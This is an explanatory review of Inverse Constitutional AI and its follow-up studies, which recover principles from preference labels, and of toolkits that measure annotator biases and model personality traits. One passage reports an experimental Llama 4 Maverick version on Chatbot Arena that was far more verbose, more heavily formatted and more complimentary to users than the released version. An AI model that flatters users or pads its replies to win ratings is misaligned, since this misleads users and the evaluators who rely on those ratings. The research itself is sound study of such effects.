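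Flipping every label removes that problem, and here the constitutions raised GPT-4o's agreement from 26.9% to 66.4%. But inverting the default annotator, so that it picks whichever text the model likes less, gave 72.3%. Inversion works only for someone who already knows that the labels are flipped, whereas ICAI had to discover this from 65 examples. Still, the test doesn't show that ICAI learned much more than that the labels were flipped. The authors suggest that a few contrary rules may put the model into an opposite persona, which then determines its choices on pairs that the rules don't cover.

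GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with the same constitutions, which GPT-4o had written. With the best one, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku reached about 59% and 60%, against 70% for GPT-4o. The researchers describe this as good transfer. Both scores are far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but still about ten points below GPT-4o's.

A larger run used all 648 pairs, half for building the constitution and half for testing. GPT-4o reached 61% on flipped labels, against 34% for the default annotator. Inverting the default annotator's choices would have given about 66%, so GPT-4o still fell short of that with five times as much data. The fine-tuned reward model did worse than ICAI in both runs, scoring 50% in the larger one and either 38% or 47% in the smaller one (the paper gives both figures). The authors accept that a reward model with plenty of data might outperform ICAI.

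Most of the method's success comes from testing and filtering. Replacing these two steps with a random draw from the clustered rules reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels from 66.4% to 40.8%, so the rules a language model proposes need to be checked against the labels. The other steps matter less. Skipping the removal of duplicates raised agreement to 70.0%, and showing the model five pairs at a time when it proposed rules raised it to 72.1%, but both changes lowered agreement on the neutral synthetic data.

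### A thesis with the same name

Timothy Kostolansky independently arrived at the same idea and name in his MIT master's thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), but he worked in the opposite order. He first clustered the preference pairs, hoping that each cluster would reflect one principle, and then had a model write principles for a cluster from ten of its pairs.

The clusters grouped questions by topic, whatever the reason for the annotator's choice. On 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, average accuracy ranged from 52% to 68% across settings. The best single cluster reached 83%, but each check used only 30 pairs. If ten clusters all had a true accuracy of 67%, the highest score would be about 80% by chance, so the 83% is weak evidence that this cluster was better than the others. Kostolansky also judged that his high-scoring clusters were probably an artefact of topics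 that happened to suit a single rule.

He also tried a synthetic dataset in which a model relabelled pairs by either a harmlessness rule or a helpfulness rule. Nearly every cluster was split about evenly between pairs labelled by each rule. This was partly because both rules often favoured the same reply, which makes it impossible to tell from the label which rule was used. The same ambiguity affects any method that works from choices alone, including that of Findeis and colleagues.

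Kostolansky proposed, as future work, writing a principle for each pair and then clustering the principles, which is the order Findeis and colleagues use. They test whether a whole constitution reproduces a dataset, whereas Kostolansky's thesis tests each principle within its own cluster, so the two sets of accuracy figures aren't comparable.

### Attempts to write better principles

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Unlocking Transparent Alignment through Enhanced Inverse Constitutional AI for Principle Extraction*, found that many proposed rules were far too narrow. One was to prefer the reply that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Findeis and colleagues introduced the 10% threshold to deal with such rules, but it is applied only after one rule has been drawn at random from each cluster. If the draw picks the hot-sauce rule, the filter will remove it, but the better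 rules in that cluster will already have been discarded, and no later step rewrites a rule.

In their first revision, they asked for more general rules and kept the rule nearest the centre of each cluster. In their second, they grouped pairs by how the two replies differed in content, style and sentiment, then asked for rules that explained three pairs at once. They tested both revisions on pairs not used to build the constitutions, with a constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, as a control.

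| Test data | Irrelevant rules | Original ICAI | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rewritten to fit known principles (50 pairs) | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Pairs with clearly different ratings (500 pairs) | 47.0% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Unfiltered harmlessness data (500 pairs) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% |

The five-point gain on clearly different pairs is probably real. The two-point difference on the rewritten replies amounts to a single pair. The revisions gained nothing on the unfiltered data, which is the hardest and most realistic test. Even the original constitution beat the irrelevant rules by only four points there. Henneking and Beger say the replies in this dataset differ so subtly that they struggled to guess the preferences themselves.

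Adding the numerical ratings to the prompt that proposes rules raised the first revision's score from 73.8% to 76.8%, probably because ratings also show how strong a preference is.

They also tried using constitutions to steer a model. With a constitution in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, won 46.7% of comparisons against the same model without one. The standard error was 5.2 points, so they detected no benefit. They report that the method also can't extract rules that depend on the request, such as long answers for coding and short ones elsewhere. Findeis and colleagues had expected a short list to lose such detail, and for individual users they used a prompt that asks for conditional rules.

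Two papers from 2026 try to capture more of the reasons behind each preference. In one, *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a model play several personas who debate each choice, then derive principles from their competing explanations. They report that this finds more nuanced structure than ICAI in preferences about creative writing. The method addresses a real problem, since one quick explanation per pair can easily miss a consideration. But the personas give their reasons after the fact, and their debate can't establish which reason the annotator had.

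*Beyond Preferences* (2026) bases its principles on people's reasons and values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution to ICAI's, but models aligned to the two scored about the same on benchmarks. ICAI is designed only to find a constitution that reproduces people's past choices, which may not be one they endorse.

### Is a list of principles a decision procedure?

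Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis himself, make the most serious criticism in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (June 2026). They argue that a flat list of principles doesn't determine any choices until someone decides how to combine them.

Suppose five rules apply to a pair of texts. Three favour text A and two favour text B, but one of the rules for B is the most accurate of the five on the training data. A majority vote picks A, while a priority vote, which follows the most accurate rule that applies, picks B. A language model that reads the constitution could pick either, because the constitution doesn't determine which answer is right.

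Clifford and colleagues call whatever combines the rules an executor, and compared five of them on three datasets with six models. They also tested ICAI+, their own refinement, which discards weak rules early and has a model rewrite middling ones after seeing where they succeed and fail. Average agreement with unseen labels was as follows:

| Executor | ICAI rules | ICAI+ rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the constitution | 64.5% | 65.5% |
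| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original rules, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice on only 73% of pairs. The language model's extra accuracy may come from its own judgement about which rules matter, in which case the constitution doesn't explain it. The single decision tree does badly partly because a tree small enough to read has to rely on a few rules and ignore the rest. To reproduce a majority vote among $d$ rules exactly, where $d$ is odd, a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 rules.

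Models also differ in how they interpret the same rule. When two models both considered a rule applicable, their answers about which text it favoured matched about 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the same model was asked again. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from inconsistency within a single model, and switching models adds about eight percentage points.

Findeis and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their definition of the problem includes the model $M$, and they warned that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Their results with GPT-3.5-Turbo also showed how much depends on the model. But they didn't measure how much of the agreement came from the rules. Given the 2026 paper, a figure such as 66.4% describes the combination of one constitution and GPT-4o.

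All five executors use a constitution, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models would have done without one. GPT-4o had done slightly better without one on AlpacaEval's original labels. The majority vote is more informative here because it can use only the votes that the rules produce. Even so, a model's own preferences can still influence how it applies a vague rule.

ICAI+ reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the accuracy gap between them shrank from about four points to one. Many of its rules contain exceptions, such as preferring specifics unless the user asked for brevity, which partly addresses Henneking and Beger's complaint about rules that depend on the request. But these longer rules are harder to apply consistently, and models agreed slightly less often on whether a rule applied at all (81%,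 down from 83%). A simple vote count now does almost as well as a language model, so a user can trace each predicted choice to the rules that produced it without losing much accuracy.

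## What do the recovered principles reveal about annotators and their biases?

Findeis and colleagues also used their method to look for annotator biases, testing rules one at a time without combining them into a constitution. A single rule may be useful even if the whole constitution reproduces only two-thirds of the choices in a dataset. For example, if annotators tend to pick the longer reply whatever it contains, a chatbot trained on their choices will probably learn to ramble, and its developers would want to know that before training.

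### The bias study

The researchers started with 1,000 pairs of replies. Half came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the replies of two chatbots. The other half came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial and value-laden topics with 1,396 annotators from many backgrounds. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposed rules that might explain the choices, and clustering reduced these to 400 candidates, which the model tested against those choices. The researchers then selected by hand the rules that looked like problematic biases. They favoured accurate rules but also kept some that applied to very few pairs. They tested the selected rules on about 13,000 pairs: 7,490 from PRISM, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena, and all 648 from AlpacaEval.

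The table gives each rule's accuracy, with its relevance in brackets. An accuracy below 50% means annotators tended to reject the reply the rule favours.

| What the rule favours | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overly lengthy" replies | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| Redundancy | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| Numbered lists | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
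| A casual, friendly tone | 41.1% (74.5%) | 43.3% (61.2%) | 43.8% (67.3%) |
| A definitive stance with no nuance | 49.1% (31.2%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| Vague generalities | 26.1% (23.1%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |
| Neutrality at the expense of information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

The result for "overly lengthy" replies is evidence of only a mild preference for longer replies, which may simply contain more useful information. GPT-4o-mini applied this rule to 97% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. It is hard to believe that nearly every pair contained an overly long reply, so the model probably just picked the longer one. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, annotators tended to reject replies with redundant information. The critical wording probably comes from the prompt used to generate rules about bad traits.

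Finished constitutions need the same caution. The best one for AlpacaEval's original labels begins with a rule to prefer redundant information, and three of the six constitutions favour verbose or redundant replies. But on the full dataset, the redundancy rule was right on only about 21 of the 47 pairs to which it applied. The mismatch could be because each constitution came from just 65 pairs, or because a different model tested the rules. Either way, that constitution is not good evidence that annotators like redundancy.

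Where the neutrality rule applied, annotators tended to choose the more neutral reply in PRISM and to reject it in Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval has only about 14 relevant pairs. The mix of questions may explain the difference between PRISM and Chatbot Arena, even if the two groups of annotators have the same values. PRISM has far more questions on topics like abortion, where a neutral answer may be sensible, than requests for things like a laptop recommendation, where it is mostly unhelpful.

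The preference for a definitive stance in Chatbot Arena fits earlier findings that annotators reward assertiveness. Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may also have been reacting against chatbots that hedge too much.

### Strong narrow biases and weak broad ones

On AlpacaEval's 648 pairs, the list rule applies to about 79. It is right on 58 and wrong on 21, a net gain of 37 correct votes. The length rule applies to about 521 pairs and is right on 272 and wrong on 249, a net gain of 23. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks rules by net correct votes, so it would rank the list rule above the length rule, even though the list rule applies to less than a sixth as many pairs.

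The list bias is also much more certain than the length bias. If AlpacaEval's annotators didn't care about length or lists, a gap of at least 23 votes on length would still turn up about 30% of the time, but a gap of at least 37 votes in 79 pairs on lists would turn up less than once in 10,000 times.

The order reverses in the larger datasets. The length rule gains about 700 net votes in Chatbot Arena and 1,120 in PRISM, while the list rule gains about 570 in each. A weak preference adds up when it affects nearly every pair, whereas a strong one that applies to few pairs hardly changes the average, even though it can decide most of those pairs. On the 79 AlpacaEval pairs, a reward model could match nearly three-quarters of the labels by checking only for a numbered list.

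The method's usual 10% relevance threshold would exclude many narrow biases. A rule that applied to 60 of AlpacaEval's pairs and was right every time would gain 60 net votes, more than either rule above, but the algorithm would drop it. For the bias study, the researchers skipped this filter and selected rules by hand. This allowed them to include rare biases, but it made the results depend on which rules they considered suspicious.

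### Two users and two regions

Findeis and colleagues also tried to describe particular people's preferences. They wrote three-rule constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, chosen because their preferences differed, and five-rule constitutions for two groups of PRISM annotators. The table shows average agreement over six runs with GPT-4o.

| Whose choices | Pairs | Own constitution | No constitution | The other's constitution |
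|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B | 9 | 94.4% | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM group A | 30 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| PRISM group B | 80 | 61.5% | 57.1% | 37.9% |

There was too little data for a separate test set, so these figures measure only how well the rules fit the choices they were derived from. The improvement over using no constitution is about one extra choice for user A and about half a choice for user B.

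The best constitution for user A includes rules to avoid anachronisms, avoid unrelated commentary on exercise, and give context about the word "plagiarism". These rules fit particular conversations and would be of little use in others, though the prompt for this experiment called for rules specific to the samples. User B's constitutions include a rule against abrupt endings, which could plausibly apply to new stories.

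The PRISM groups are based on a finding by the dataset's creators that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7B higher than average and people born in another ranked Llama-2-7B lower. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which group A had preferred Mistral-7B and 80 in which group B had rejected Llama-2-7B. Group A's constitutions mostly favor concise replies, and group B's often favor more detail. The improvement was larger here, at nearly six pairs for group A and between three and four for group B.

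But the way they selected the pairs makes these results hard to interpret. Mistral-7B wins all 30 of group A's pairs, so any rule that distinguishes its replies from other models' will reproduce the labels, no matter who chose them. If Mistral-7B usually wrote shorter replies, people from anywhere who preferred it would produce a rule about conciseness. To find out why group A liked it more than others did, the researchers would have needed to compare these constitutions with ones built from other people's choices of the same model.

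### From a principle to a motive

Even with plenty of data, a rule that fits someone's choices may not be the rule they used. Suppose an annotator always picks the reply with more examples, and in 80 of 100 pairs this is also the longer reply. The rule "pick the longer reply" will be right 80% of the time, although the annotator never thought about length. The other 20 pairs could distinguish the two rules, but the algorithm scores each rule separately and doesn't look for such pairs. The annotator may also have used a third trait that no candidate rule mentions.

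Findeis and colleagues accept this limitation and compare it to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases in which quite different models fit the same data equally well. They argue that a harmful rule is still worth finding whatever the annotators' motives, because a reward model trained on the same labels may learn it without anyone noticing.

This reply is convincing about training, since a reward model learns from the labels without access to the reasons behind them. But the reward model could equally learn another rule that fits them. A matching rule is therefore a reason to test the reward model directly, for instance by padding responses with empty sentences and checking whether their scores go up, but it is very weak evidence of what the annotators were thinking.

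That matters most for claims about groups of people. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could cherry-pick an explanation to support a prejudice, and their software displays a warning whenever it generates a constitution. A rule unrelated to a group's choices still has about a 5% chance of matching them on at least 20 of 30 pairs. Among 400 such rules, about 20 would do that well by luck, and a malicious user could publish the most insulting one.

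A harmless-looking constitution also doesn't show that the data is unbiased. The researchers found no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities, but they attribute this partly to small datasets and the method's focus on broad rules. A bias that affected one pair in 200 would appear in only about five of the 1,000 pairs used to propose rules, and each of those choices might also have an innocent explanation. They think finding such biases would take more data, more candidate rules per pair, and attention to rules that are accurate only on small subsets.

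The models that propose and test the rules are also biased. Earlier research has found that AI judges tend to favour whichever reply comes first, longer replies, and text similar to their own. Asking the model to judge each pair in both orders helps with the order bias, but it doesn't help if the model never proposes the relevant rule.

### Cleaning the data

Findeis and colleagues propose several remedies for developers who find a bias. Developers could remove some of the pairs that support it, add pairs that go against it, or change how they collect preferences. They could also remove the biased rule from the constitution and have a model label new pairs with the edited version. Findeis and colleagues test none of these remedies, but they note that filtering and rebalancing have worked in other contexts.

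Filtering the Chatbot Arena sample until longer and shorter replies win equally often would mean discarding about 700 pairs, or 14% of the data. Many of the longer replies in those pairs presumably won because they were better, so filtering would also remove some information about quality.

The closest evidence on relabelling comes from an experiment that did not edit the constitutions. A model given a constitution derived from 100 labels about helpfulness or harmlessness reproduced 1,000 further labels of the same kind better than the default annotator did. It is less clear whether deleting a rule also removes the bias. A model given a constitution still relies partly on its own judgement, so one biased towards long replies may keep choosing them after the rule about length is deleted.

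### Feedback Forensics

In September 2025, four of the five researchers who wrote the original paper released *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that tests individual rules on a larger scale. It measures what they call AI personality, meaning traits other than capabilities, such as tone and style, that distinguish one model's replies from another's.

An AI judge reads each pair and decides which reply shows more of a given trait, or that the trait doesn't apply. The software compares these votes with people's choices to see which traits people favour. To describe a particular model, it compares the votes with a label that always selects that model's reply. The result is a number called strength:

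$$\text{strength} = \text{relevance} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

This equals correct votes minus incorrect votes, divided by the number of pairs, which is the ranking rule of Inverse Constitutional AI on a scale from −1 to 1. On the earlier AlpacaEval figures, the list rule would score about 0.06 and the length rule about 0.04.

The toolkit can still generate new rules automatically, but its main experiments use a fixed list of 40 traits so that results are comparable across datasets. When Findeis and colleagues tested Inverse Constitutional AI on 1,000 pairs, most of the rules it proposed were specific to single comparisons, and the judge reproduced the labels no better with the resulting constitutions than without them. The method did find one trait missing from the fixed list, the level of detail.

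They examined about 10,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, 10,000 from MultiPref and 8,000 from PRISM, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The table shows the strength of some of the traits.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
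| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

In the Chatbot Arena data, the longer reply won about 58% of the time. The earlier study found 57% with a different judge and a different sample, so the bias toward longer replies is probably real.

MultiPref has labels from experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo for the same pairs. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The authors suggest that non-experts and AI models may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, replacing expert annotators with a model would slightly increase the length bias.

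Preferences also depend on the task, which a single figure for a whole dataset doesn't show. In the paper's first version, Findeis and colleagues split Chatbot Arena's writing requests by type. Verbosity scored 0.20 for songs and 0.16 for CVs and cover letters, but −0.03 for professional emails, where people preferred concise replies.

Strength can also hide a bias that affects few comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, offensiveness was relevant to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs, but the more offensive reply won about 87% of the time. Perhaps many of those users had asked for something offensive. The trait is so rare that its strength is only 0.005. The authors chose this measure because widely relevant traits are more informative for most users. The toolkit also reports accuracy and relevance separately, and those figures are worth checking when looking for harmful biases.

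The toolkit's clearest result about models is that the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick competing on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 behaved very differently from the version Meta released for public download that month. On the same prompts, the experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.92 for complimenting the user, relative to the public one. Chatbot Arena's visitors tend to reward length and formatting, but not compliments, which scored only 0.02 in the 2024 data. The measurements can't show what Meta was aiming for.

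The first version of the paper also compared six models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. A 2026 revision instead follows the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini families over about a year, again relative to GPT-4o. ChatGPT changed the most. Across all 40 traits, the largest gap on each trait between two models in the same family averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. Between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat, verbosity fell from 0.23 to −0.85 and the use of bold and italics from 0.69 to −0.50. Newer models have since replaced all the models in this comparison.

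These findings depend on the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two authors labelled ten traits on 101 pairs without seeing its votes. Where they and Gemini both marked a trait as relevant, they chose the same reply 88% of the time on average. Agreement was 95% for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness. Gemini also tended to mark the same replies as correct, long, well structured and confident, so some of the apparent preference for factual correctness may be a preference for length and formatting.

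The same check included GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the earlier bias study. It agreed with the human labellers 91% of the time about which reply was more verbose, but only 52% of the time about whether verbosity was relevant. The check required three unanimous votes from the model, which makes "not relevant" more likely, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Still, the earlier study's relevance figures are probably less reliable than its accuracy figures for length.

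The revised paper repeats the model comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The two judges nearly always agreed on the direction of a difference when both found it statistically significant. Among the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 for politeness relative to GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but −0.22 with Claude Haiku. The results don't show whether a judge favours its own model family or understands "polite" differently, and the paper recommends confirming any difference between families with a judge from another family.
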